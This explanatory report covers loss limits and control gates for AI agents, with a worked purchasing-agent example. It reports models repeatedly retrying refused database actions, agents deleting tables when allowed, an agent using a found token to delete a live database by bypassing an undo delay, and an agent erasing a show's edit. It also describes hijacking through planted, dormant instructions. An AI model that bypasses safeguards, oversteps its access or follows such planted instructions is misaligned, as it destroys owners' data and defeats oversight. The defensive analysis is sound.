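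Researchers have measured shared errors in forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. For n agents with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent agents is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten agents on one model were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Across different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

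Using several vendors may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how varied a group of models is.

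These figures may overstate the risk of shared payment errors. Forecasters are often wrong at the same time because an event surprises them all, whereas a duplicate invoice is easy to detect from past receipts. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on what researchers count as independent and which models and questions they compare. A firm could get more relevant evidence by giving its own agents the same bad invoices and counting how many agents pay each one.

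A hijacked agent can also hijack others by sending them messages. If each hijacked agent messages four others, and each message has a 30% chance of hijacking its recipient, each hijacked agent will hijack 1.2 others on average. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attack can spread through a large part of the fleet once this average exceeds one. At 1.2, a large outbreak would reach about 31% of a big fleet. If only 20% of messages succeeded, the average would be 0.8 and the attack would die out. Restricting which agents can message each other therefore reduces the risk, even if the agents run on different models.

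A cap on the whole fleet should allow for every agent reaching its own cap at the same time. Ten agents with monthly caps of $5,000 each could lose $50,000 in a month. If the firm can tolerate only $20,000, it needs a shared limit or lower individual caps. But in a busy month when every agent needs $3,000, a shared limit of $20,000 would hold up $10,000 of legitimate purchases.

The firm can also reduce shared failures by moving one agent to a new model version before the rest. If the update is faulty, the first agent can lose at most $5,000 while the others keep working on the old version. This doesn't help against an attack that works on both versions, so the firm still needs to limit the fleet's total spending.

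### Attempts to estimate agent losses

Nagaraj and Lee say that all their parameters are illustrative and were not estimated from data. Their dollar figures show how the factors interact, but a firm shouldn't use them to set a cap.

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closer to estimating real losses. They found no closed insurance claims for AI agents, so they combined 25,000 simulated tasks with records of 1,000 real runs by coding agents. They used 31 public cases to set the scale of the losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules for classifying losses but doesn't confirm the amounts. Xu and colleagues say their results are suitable for comparing policies, not for setting final insurance rates.

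More accurate insurance prices did not reduce the worst losses, because insurance only changes who pays for them. But when software used the agent's actions so far to decide when to step in, the average loss in the worst 5% of the coding runs fell by 72%. This method reviewed 18.8% of runs, while a broader review scheme had to review 51.3% for the same protection.

*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) estimates the risk left after controls as (1 − κ) × the agent's original risk, where κ is the effectiveness of the controls. If human approval cuts unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20, κ is 0.8. But calculating κ this way counts incidents rather than dollars. If the 80 prevented actions would have cost $50 each and the other 20 cost $5,000 each, approval prevents only $4,000 of $104,000 in losses, or about 4%. Dixon tested the wider method on daily share prices, so the results don't show how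 often agents make mistakes or what those mistakes cost.

Insurers face the same lack of data. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a pricing formula that also multiplies severity, probability and exposure, with an extra charge for failures that hit many customers at once. They note that public databases of AI incidents rarely, if ever, give exact costs. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but AI use grew faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The largest losses appeared to grow over the same period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even a real fall in the incident rate wouldn't necessarily mean lower losses. If incidents became 80% rarer and the average cost rose tenfold, the expected loss per use would double.

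Until insurers have better claims data, Trout and colleagues recommend estimating how often an agent fails from ordinary performance tests, and how bad a failure could be from deliberate attacks. A firm can do the same on a smaller scale, using test accounts so that the attacks don't cost real money. Insurers currently manage shared failures by refusing to cover some of them and limiting payouts to tens of millions of dollars.

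## Pricing each action against a loss budget: the Authority Frontier experiment

Nagaraj and Lee's formula estimates an average loss over many actions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) instead proposes a software gate that prices each action just before the agent takes it. The price, called a reserve as in insurance, is a cautious estimate of what the action could lose. Reserves use up a fixed budget, and the agent may take an action only if its reserve fits within what remains.

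Chen leaves the testing to companion experiments. They measure the Authority Frontier, a curve that shows how much the gate lets an agent do at each budget size.

### Seven classes of action

The gate sorts every action into one of seven classes. If an action doesn't fit the budget, the software can carry out a safe substitute, which does as much of the job as possible without committing the firm to anything.

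| Class | Example | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | View an order | None needed |
| Adding data | Save an internal note | None needed |
| Changing data | Update an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destroying data | Delete a database table | Log the proposed deletion |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | Draft the payment for approval |
| Large payment | Issue a refund | Draft the payment for approval |
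| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Save the email as a draft |

Reading and adding data use none of the budget. The reserve for any other action depends on how much riskier it is than its substitute. The firm has to set the substitutes in advance, because otherwise someone could shrink an action's reserve by picking a substitute almost as risky as the action itself.

### One refund through the gate

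Suppose a customer-service agent has a budget of 500 and wants to refund a customer $200. One rule in the experiments sets the reserve at 1.5 times the amount by which a customer's recent refunds exceed $50. For this refund, the reserve is 1.5 × $150, or 225.

1. **Quote.** The software puts the request into a standard form, checks it against the order, looks up the substitute and calculates the reserve of 225. The budget doesn't change yet.
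2. **Bind.** Since 225 is less than 500, the software sets it aside, leaving 275. It then issues a signed token that allows only this refund and expires after a set time.
3. **Commit.** The payment software checks the token and confirms that the order hasn't changed since the quote. If an employee has refunded the customer in the meantime, the token is void and the software has to quote again. Otherwise it pays the refund.

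The model never holds the payment credentials, so a hijacked model can request a refund but can't issue a token. The gate offers no protection if an attacker reaches the payment system another way.

If the agent now tries to refund the same customer another $200, the total rises to $400 and the reserve to 525. The increase of 300 exceeds the remaining 275, so the software drafts the refund or sends it to a person. The gate doesn't return the first 225 even if the first refund turns out to be correct, so an agent that makes no mistakes will still use up its budget.

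### The guarantee and its cost on long tasks

Write L_s for the extra loss from action s, compared with its substitute, and R_s for its reserve. The software has to set each reserve high enough that the loss exceeds it with probability at most α_s, given everything known at that point. It also has to keep the sum of these probabilities at or below α. The chance that at least one reserve is too small is then

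P(L_s > R_s for some s) ≤ Σ P(L_s > R_s) ≤ Σ α_s ≤ α.

With probability at least 1 − α, therefore, no loss exceeds its reserve. The total loss then cannot exceed the total reserves, which the gate keeps within the budget. This holds even if the agent's errors are linked.

The experiments give each of T actions an equal share of α, or α/T, which makes the gate very cautious on long tasks. Suppose the firm sets α at 5%, and each $200 refund has a 0.2% chance of being a mistake that loses the whole amount.

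| | 10 refunds | 100 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed chance that a reserve is too small | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Smallest valid reserve per refund | $0 | $200 |
| Total reserve | $0 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss | $4 | $40 |

With 10 refunds, the 0.2% risk is below the allowed 0.5%, so the guarantee requires no reserve. With 100 refunds, the risk is above the allowed 0.05%, so each reserve must cover the full $200, and the budget works exactly like a limit on total spending.

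A firm that set one reserve for all 100 refunds would need far less. The refunds contain 0.2 mistakes on average, so the chance of five or more mistakes can't exceed 0.2/5, or 4%, even if the mistakes are linked. A reserve of $800, enough for four mistakes, would therefore cover the total loss with at least 96% probability. The gate requires $20,000 because each refund's loss must stay within its own reserve.

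Justifying a small α_s also takes a lot of data. By the calculation used earlier for error-free tests, a firm would need about 6,000 independent refunds without a mistake to show that the error rate is below 0.05%.

Chen's own proof covers a risk price instead of the actual loss. The price is (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)], where L is the loss and a higher γ gives more weight to large losses. With γ at 0.01, a 10% chance of losing $200 has a price of about $49, though the expected loss is $20. A budget that covers the $49 could still be too small if the firm loses the $200. The version used in the experiments is more useful to a firm that wants to limit its actual losses.

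Both versions depend on accurate reserves. Chen warns that reserves based on past actions may become invalid once the agent changes its behavior in response to the gate. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proves a similar guarantee for a shared risk budget and shows how selecting which actions reach the gate can break it. Suppose half of all refund requests carry no risk of fraud and half carry a 2% risk. An estimate of 1% is right on average. But if the agent settles the risk-free requests some other way and sends only the others to the gate, the true risk is twice the estimate.

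The guarantee also covers only the loss an action causes beyond what its substitute would have caused. If a customer leaves because the agent drafted a refund instead of paying it, that loss doesn't count against the budget. Chen doesn't claim that the gate improves results overall, since an agent that can't take one action may do something worse elsewhere or give up.

### The refund simulation

The first experiment used a simulated customer-service agent in five scenarios: a routine return, a refund flagged for fraud, a small goodwill coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. Losses included wrongful refunds and compliance penalties. Refusing a legitimate request also counted as a loss, so a gate that blocked everything would still incur losses.

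The table shows the share of authority that each control released. This share gives more weight to riskier classes and larger payments, so it doesn't measure how many customers got what they needed.

| Control | Authority released | Mean loss per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1.00 | $302 |
| Static cap on each action | 0.747 | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 0.20 | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 0.40 | $42 |
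| Budget of 400 | 0.63 | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 0.77 | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 1.00 | $302 |

The static cap blocked about a quarter of the agent's authority but reduced the loss by only 5%. With a budget of 700, the gate released slightly more authority than the cap and cut the loss by about half. A budget of 400 looks like the better choice here, because raising the budget from 400 to 700 released another 0.14 of authority but nearly tripled the loss.

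This comparison favors the gate, but it doesn't show that a depleting budget is generally better than a static cap. The experiment reports only one setting of the cap, and a lower one might have blocked the expensive actions too. The gate also differed from the cap by both pricing actions by class and keeping a running total. A static cap with a different amount for each class would have shown which difference mattered.

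The budget also reset in each scenario, so the simulation never tested what happens when morning refunds leave too little budget for the afternoon. Across only five scenarios, the $140 difference in mean loss totals $700, and one or two scenarios could account for most of it. The designer also chose the loss values, so the dollar figures are not estimates of what a real firm would lose.

### The database replay

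The second experiment tested agents that maintain a database. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.1) each worked through four scenarios 30 times with no gate, for a total of 360 runs. The software then replayed the same proposed actions through the gate with different budgets, so any difference in the results came from the gate, not from chance variation in the models' answers.

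| Budget | Mean loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53.3% |

Without a gate, the three models lost about $1,075 on average. Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, removed most of the gate's protection because deleting a table needed a reserve of roughly 6,400. The gate therefore allowed deletion only at budgets above that amount.

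A firm could easily cross such a line by accident. For example, it might raise the budget so that the agent can make more routine changes in a day, and the larger budget would also let the agent delete a table. A separate ban on deletion would prevent this.

The reserves were also much larger than the losses. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) reports an average reserve of about 7,131 for actions that lost about $1,350 when they went wrong. In a live test, cleaning up old rows used a reserve of about 5,750, although a mistake cost only $700. Deleting a table cost nearly twice as much as that mistake but needed a reserve only about 11% larger. With reserves this close together, the budget does little to steer an agent towards the safer action.

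A third experiment replayed records from a public test in which GPT-4o served simulated customers, using 30 records with shoppers and 30 with airline passengers. The table shows the budget at which the gate released half of the agent's authority.

| Task | Budget for half release |
|---|---|
| Refunds | 289 |
| Online shop | 576 |
| Airline | 1,014 |
| Database | 6,457 |

The published results for the database are inconsistent. The summary gives 6,457, but the detailed results put the figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested. The figure of 6,457 is probably right, because the detailed results also give a release of 0.55 at 8,000, which is already more than half.

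The budgets differ by a factor of 22, so a firm can't copy a budget from one kind of agent to another. The curves also rise in steps. In the airline records, raising the budget from 500 to 750 increased the estimated loss from 25 to 356 because the larger budget allowed the agent to make bookings. A firm choosing a budget should therefore find out which actions a slightly higher budget would allow.

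### Splitting, reordering and disguised actions

Further tests checked whether an agent could lower the reserve an action needed by presenting the same action differently. In one, the agent had a budget of 500 and tried to give a customer $500. A single refund needed a reserve of 675, so the gate blocked it. But ten $50 coupons all went through, because each fell under the threshold for small payments and needed no reserve.

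The fix was to add up everything the customer had received. If E is the customer's running total and Φ(E) is the reserve for that total, each new payment adds Φ(E after) − Φ(E before). When the software adds these differences together, the intermediate totals cancel:

total reserve = Φ(final total) − Φ(starting total).

Ten coupons therefore need the same 675 as one refund. But the first coupon is free and each later one needs 75, so an agent with a budget of 500 could still issue seven coupons, worth $350. The revised gate prices the whole set before paying any of it, and rejects all ten. This works only if the later coupons are known in advance. If the agent asks for them one at a time, the limit is still $350.

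The totals also have to cover every session and account. In Chen's example, ten $100 refunds in separate sessions need no reserve, but the same $1,000 counted as one total needs a reserve of 500.

Reordering actions made no difference once the software sorted each set into a standard order. A refund, an outside message and a data change needed 1,000 in total whichever came first. A permanent deletion also still needed the full reserve when it was labeled as "archiving" an account. But an early version of the gate priced a command to delete a table at 230 instead of 1,000, and let it run, when the command was sent through a general-purpose database tool. The revised version reads the command itself, but the fix covers only the kinds of command in the test.

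These are single examples that the designer wrote and then fixed, so they show which rules a gate needs but not how well it would stop a determined attacker.

In a pilot of six runs, the model Kimi K2.5 never produced a correctly formed request, so it did no damage. Chen argues that a firm shouldn't count this as safe behavior, because the least reliable model would then look like the cheapest to insure. The gate instead prices an unclear request at its most expensive likely meaning. If a request could mean an action with a reserve of 200 or one with a reserve of 400, the gate uses 400.

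### What models did after a refusal

Replayed actions can't show how an agent reacts to the gate, so a smaller experiment ran the three models live on two database tasks, five times for each setting. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs. But that budget was far too small to allow any of the risky actions, so a simple ban on them would have done the same.

The models kept proposing priced actions after the first refusal. The table gives the average number of these further proposals, with 95% intervals in brackets.

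| Model | Removing an old table | Cleaning up old rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 (1.4–2.6) | 1.2 (0.4–2.2) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.4 (1.0–1.8) | 2.0 (2.0–2.0) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 (0.4–1.6) | 2.4 (2.0–2.8) |

The models' ranking reversed between the tasks, so one test isn't enough to tell which model is generally more persistent. With only five runs each, the averages are also imprecise. But every model tried again after a refusal. A refused request uses none of the budget, so an agent can keep looking for a version that passes. A firm could pause an agent after two or three refusals and have someone check what it was trying to do.

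The models also differed when the budget was large enough to allow deleting the table. With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, while DeepSeek V3.1 deleted it in two. DeepSeek's average loss was therefore $540, compared with $1,350 for each GPT model. Two firms with the same limits could have very different losses if they use different models. All three models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their ranking is weak evidence about current agents.

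### Compared with a plain cap

A cap on total spending needs only the amount of each payment. The gate also needs the right class for every tool the agent can use, a substitute for each risky action, and an estimate of how much each action could lose. Someone has to update these whenever the agent gets a new tool or a supplier changes its refund policy.

Tracking the budget takes little computing time. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a similar budget shared by several agents and measured about 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm one action. That test ran in one computer's memory, and a real system would also have to save each entry and keep several computers in agreement. Estimating the loss can take much more computation. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates the risk of each step by sampling several possible outputs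 and compares it with what is left of a shared budget.

A priced budget can allow more useful work for the same risk. Mohammadi simulated agents making a mix of refundable and final purchases. A budget that charged each purchase for the money the firm was unlikely to recover allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on the full amounts. This ratio fell to 1.2 as the types of purchase became more alike. A firm whose agent makes only final payments would therefore gain little from pricing each action.

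Sharing one loss budget across all the agents mattered more than pricing each action. In Mohammadi's main simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each spend up to $50,000 per order, and the firm could tolerate $250,000 of losses. When a price alert led all the agents to buy at once, losses under individual limits averaged 2.4 times the firm's tolerance. With 1,000 agents, they averaged 48 times. The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in all 300 runs. A cap on the agents' combined spending would also have kept losses within $250,000 without pricing each action, but it would have stopped more purchases.

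Setting the charges too low removes much of the protection. When Mohammadi halved them, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When the event that set off the buying also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded it in 59% of runs, although the budget still appeared to be within its limit. Charging too much only blocks useful purchases, which the firm can notice and correct, so Mohammadi recommends erring on the high side.

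Suppose a travel agent has a budget of $1,000 and makes refundable hotel bookings of $200 each. A plain cap would allow five bookings. If the firm expects to recover at least 80% of each booking, it could reserve $40 for each and allow 25, worth $5,000. But if all 25 are with one hotel chain and the chain goes bankrupt, the firm could lose the whole $5,000. A second cap of, say, $2,500 on the full value of the bookings would still allow 12 and would limit the loss to $2,500 if the refund estimates are wrong.

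## A worked example: limits for a purchasing agent

Suppose a purchasing agent orders supplies for a firm's offices and makes 200 purchases a month, about ten on each of 20 working days. The figures in this example are assumptions unless the text names a source, so a firm should substitute its own.

| Size of purchase | Purchases a month | Average price | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 180 | $40 | $7,200 |
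| $100 to $300 | 14 | $180 | $2,520 |
| $300 to $1,000 | 5 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Above $1,000 | 1 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

An employee can review an order before the agent pays. Each review costs $6 of working time and catches any error. If nobody reviews a mistaken order, the firm loses 60% of the price on average and gets the rest back through returns and refunds.

### The cap on each purchase

A review is worth its cost if the firm would otherwise expect to lose more than $6. If p is the chance of an error, the two costs are equal when

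p × 0.6 × price = $6.

For a $40 order, this gives a break-even error rate of 25%, so reviewing orders of that size saves money only if the agent gets more than one in four wrong. For the $2,500 order, the break-even rate is 0.4%.

The firm doesn't know the agent's true error rate, but it can use the 95% upper bound from error-free tests. The table shows how many error-free tests bring that bound down to each break-even rate.

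| Size of purchase | Break-even error rate | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error | Cap the agent then gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 25% | 11 | 18 | $100 |
| $100 to $300 | 5.6% | 53 | 84 | $300 |
| $300 to $1,000 | 2% | 149 | 236 | $1,000 |
| Above $1,000 | 0.4% | 748 | 1,185 | $2,500 |

Under this adaptive schedule, the firm reviews every order until the agent has passed 11 tests, then raises the cap in steps as the agent passes more.

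After 80 clean tests, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is 3.7%. That is below the 5.6% break-even rate for orders of $100 to $300 but above the 2% rate for the next band, so the schedule allows a $300 cap. The monthly costs at a 3.7% error rate confirm this.

| Cap | Cost of reviews | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| $100 | $120 | $159 | $279 |
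| $300 | $36 | $214 | $250 |
| $1,000 | $6 | $269 | $275 |
| No cap | $0 | $325 | $325 |

Most of the saving comes from letting the agent place small orders alone. After that, choosing a limit of $100, $300 or $1,000 changes the total by less than $30 a month. Letting the agent place the largest order alone would save one $6 review a month, which isn't worth 748 tests, so the firm can keep reviewing that order.

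IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from a Singapore government agency, gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need human approval. Having a person approve every payment would cost this firm $1,200 a month. The guidance also mentions requiring approval only for purchases above a set amount, which would cost the firm much less.

The schedule uses average prices, so it is slightly too generous at the top of each band. A $300 order, with a break-even rate of 3.3%, needs 89 clean tests, and a $1,000 order needs 299. At these costs, each clean test adds roughly $3.30 to the cap, so a cautious firm would set the cap at about $270 after 80 clean tests.

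### Where the tests come from

While staff review every order, the agent completes 53 in about six days. But roughly 48 of those would be under $100, so the firm would learn little from them about mistakes on larger orders. Collecting 53 orders of $100 to $300 would take almost four months, and collecting 149 in the next band would take two and a half years. The firm can save time by building test orders from past staff requests for which it already knows the right purchase.

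A program in Utah uses a similar schedule for an AI system, made by Doctronic, that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone, and about 10% are then sampled at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately prevents a good record in one class from giving the system more freedom in another.

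The program also shows why tests should resemble the real work. Doctronic told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports. In the first five months of the program, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the system's renewal recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The tasks differed, the sample was small, and a disagreement isn't always an error. But if a purchasing agent's error rate were 0.8% in tests and 9% in real use, the break-even price would fall from $1,250 to $111.

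The firm also has to decide what to do when a test fails. If it restarts the count, even a poor agent will eventually pass by luck. An agent that gets 5.6% of orders wrong would need about 350 tests on average to pass 53 in a row. The firm should therefore keep the error in its count, which raises the requirement for a $300 cap from 53 tests to 84. It can start a new count once someone has found and fixed the cause, because the old results then describe a different agent.

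Once the cap rises, nobody sees most of the agent's orders, so the firm could miss a decline in quality. Factories have the same problem when they stop inspecting every item. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, inspectors check every unit until a set number in a row have no defects, and then check only a sample. With a $300 cap, reviewing a random 10% of the orders that would otherwise go unreviewed would cost this firm about $116 a month. If a fault raised the error rate to 20%, reviewers would find the first error in the sample after about five working days on average.

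### The daily cap

Suppose the agent has now reached the $1,000 cap. The firm also needs a daily cap on total spending, excluding orders a person has approved, in case someone hijacks the agent. It assumes a 0.5% chance of a hijacking each month and expects to notice within three working days. It also assumes that the attacker would spend the full allowance each day and that 90% of the money would never be recovered.

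With a daily cap of $2,000, the loss from a hijacking is

$2,000 × 3 × 0.9 = $5,400.

Multiplying by 0.5% gives an expected loss of only $27 a month, which alone gives the firm little reason to lower the cap. But the chance of at least one hijacking over five years is about 26%, and a hijacking would cost the firm $5,400.

If the firm can tolerate losing only $3,000, it has to lower the cap to

$3,000 / (3 × 0.9) = $1,111,

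or about $1,110. Alternatively, it could keep the $2,000 cap and detect a hijacking within one day, which would limit the loss to $1,800. Detection within two days would not be enough, because the loss would be $3,600.

The firm should set the cap to zero on days when the agent has no work, because an attack from Friday to Tuesday would otherwise cost almost $5,000.

Assuming that 90% of the money is lost is cautious. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that an FBI team froze 61% of the $833 million in domestic fraudulent transfers it handled in 2025. If this firm could recover 61%, its loss under a $2,000 cap would be $2,340, which is within its tolerance. But frozen money may not be returned, and the FBI's cases averaged about $233,000, so a firm that loses $5,400 may not get the same help. AFP (2025), an association for corporate finance staff, found that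 only 22% of organizations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 frauds by employees and managers, 56% of victims recovered nothing.

### Purchases a lower cap delays

The agent spends an average of $611 a day without approval, so most days fit under either cap. A typical day has nine small orders totaling $360. The table shows what happens on busier days.

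| Day's purchases | Total | $2,000 cap | $1,110 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 small orders, one of $180 and one of $500 | $1,040 | All pass | All pass |
| 9 small orders and one of $900 | $1,260 | All pass | The $900 order waits |
| 9 small orders and two of $500 | $1,360 | All pass | One $500 order waits |
| 40 small orders to restock an office | $1,600 | All pass | 13 small orders wait |

An order delayed by the cap can go through the next day or after a person approves it. The lower cap reduces the expected loss from $27 to $15 a month, and that saving covers only two extra reviews. If the cap delays more than two extra orders a month, the firm pays more in an average month in return for a smaller loss in a bad one. The firm can reduce the number of reviews by approving a planned restock as a single batch.

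A lower cap can also prevent wasteful purchases. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) tested ordering agents that could not exceed a fixed budget. The budget stopped them from placing very large orders after running out of stock, and reduced total supply-chain costs by 3% for agents on a small model that already performed well. Over-ordering was a major cost in that experiment, so an office-supplies agent may save less.

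### An attacker who waits

Passing tests can't limit the loss from a patient attacker. An attacker could plant instructions that take effect only once the agent can place $1,000 orders without approval. Until then the agent would pass every test, and its clean record would help the attacker by justifying a higher limit, as a good payment history does for a borrower committing bust-out fraud.

The firm should therefore let clean tests raise the cap on each purchase but not the daily cap. The daily cap depends on how much the firm can afford to lose, so it should stay at $1,110 whether the agent has passed 149 tests or 10,000. An attacker who waited for the purchase cap to rise could make larger single payments but could not take more in a day.

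A careful attacker might also spend too little to attract attention. Under a $1,110 daily cap, the agent's ordinary purchases leave about $500 a day unused. If an attacker took that much each day for 20 working days before anyone noticed, the firm would lose about $9,000, three times what it can tolerate. A second cap of $14,000 a month on unapproved purchases would leave only $1,780 above the agent's normal spending. To take more, the attacker would have to use money meant for supplies, and the employees waiting for them would probably complain.

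Frauds by people often last much longer than three days, and the typical case in the ACFE study lasted 12 months. Frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $100,000 for those that lasted 7 to 12 months. The median loss was $50,000 when the person had worked at the organization for less than a year and $200,000 when they had been there for more than ten. That fits the idea that trust increases exposure, although long-serving employees may also hold more senior jobs. The study asked investigators for their largest recent case, so these losses are probably higher than in a typical fraud.

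### A limit on deleting records

Suppose the agent also removes duplicate entries and expired quotes from the purchasing database, about 20 records a day. The firm makes a backup every night. An employee can restore and check 60 records an hour, and the firm is willing to allow four hours for repairs, which is enough for 240 records. If the firm takes three days to notice a problem, the limit should be 80 records a day.

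The limit depends on every record being in a tested backup, so the agent should not be able to delete records created since the last such backup. It also should not be able to delete anything permanently. Instead, software can hide the records the agent deletes and keep them until an employee approves their removal.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes what can happen without these restrictions. An agent found an access token on a user's computer and used it to delete a live database at Railway, a hosting company. The token gave access to the user's whole account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent sent its command through another route, which deleted the database immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to that route. It now also delays the deletion of backups.

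A 48-hour delay would still be too short for this firm, which takes three days to notice a problem. A delay of at least a week would leave time for repairs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage software systems, is stricter. It requires approval for deletions in test systems and blocks them completely in live ones. That would be safer for this firm too, but a person would have to delete the 20 old records each day.

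The firm should ban the agent from deleting irreplaceable files. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

### Which figures matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The starting case has a 3.7% error rate, three days to detection and reviewers who catch every error. The monthly cost covers reviews and ordinary errors, with a $300 cap on each purchase. The hijacking loss assumes a $2,000 daily cap.

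| Change | Break-even price for review | Monthly cost | Hijacking loss | Daily cap for a $3,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $272 | $250 | $5,400 | $1,111 |
| Error rate of 1% | $1,000 | $94 | $5,400 | $1,111 |
| Error rate of 10% | $100 | $619 | $5,400 | $1,111 |
| Detection in 1 day | $272 | $250 | $1,800 | $3,333 |
| Detection in 20 working days | $272 | $250 | $36,000 | $167 |
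| Reviewers miss half of errors | $544 | $305 | $5,400 | $1,111 |

Detection time has the largest effect on how much the firm could lose. If detection takes 20 working days, the daily cap has to fall to $167, which is too low to cover even an ordinary day's small orders. The error rate matters most for the average monthly cost and the cap on each purchase. A firm that wants to avoid a large loss should therefore speed up detection before running more tests.

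The chance of hijacking is the hardest figure to estimate, but it doesn't affect the daily cap. If the chance were 2% a month instead of 0.5%, the expected loss under a $2,000 cap would rise from $27 to $108.

If reviewers miss half of the errors, each review is worth less, so the break-even price doubles to $544. The formula then supports a higher cap, even though the firm is losing more money. Improving the reviews would be more sensible than raising the cap.

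Careless reviewers can also make the test results misleading. If reviewers judge the 80 tests and miss half of the agent's errors there too, the tests show only that the rate of caught errors is below 3.7%. The true error rate could be 7.4%, which would make the expected loss on unreviewed orders $429 a month instead of $214, and no one could tell from the test record.

The firm can test its reviewers by putting orders it knows are bad into their queue. ASTM (2021), a standards organization, describes a similar practice called checking inspection, in which a factory re-examines a sample of items its inspectors have already checked. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, because reviewers get tired of alerts and may trust a system too much after it has performed well. The agency's May 2026 update added case studies on this problem, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA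 updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### When limits should fall

The firm should decide in advance which events will lower a limit, and have software apply the change immediately.

| Event | Change |
|---|---|
| A review finds an error | Recalculate the cap on each purchase with the error included |
| The model, instructions or tools change | Review every order until the new version passes its tests |
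| Checks become less frequent | Lower the daily cap to $3,000 / (0.9 × days to detection) |
| The agent shows signs of hijacking | Stop all payments and deletions |
| A backup fails a restore test | Stop all deletions |

One error in 80 tests raises the upper bound on the agent's error rate from 3.7% to 5.8%, just above the 5.6% break-even rate. The cap therefore falls from $300 to $100 until the agent passes four more tests. If the employee who checks the purchases goes on leave and errors would take seven working days to detect, the daily cap falls to about $475.

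The full review after a model change resembles a rule in *MIL-STD-1916*, which requires inspectors to return to checking every unit after a defect, a change in the product or a production break of more than three operating days. A break may also matter for a purchasing agent, since prices and suppliers' websites can change while it is idle.

The firm can rerun its test orders on a new version of the agent before using it. If the new version passes 149 of them, it can start with the $1,000 cap. But if staff keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes those orders, the results no longer show how it will handle new ones, so the firm should hold back some test orders that nobody has used for adjustments. It should also repeat some tests every week, because a provider may update a model without the firm noticing.

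These rules will sometimes lower a limit unnecessarily. Sending every order to a person for a week would cost this firm about $300, far less than the $5,400 it could lose to a hijacking under the $2,000 daily cap. The firm can therefore afford to lower limits on weak evidence. Unlike a payment provider's cap under the EU fraud-rate ladder, an agent's cap should fall at once and rise again only after the agent passes the required tests and a person agrees.
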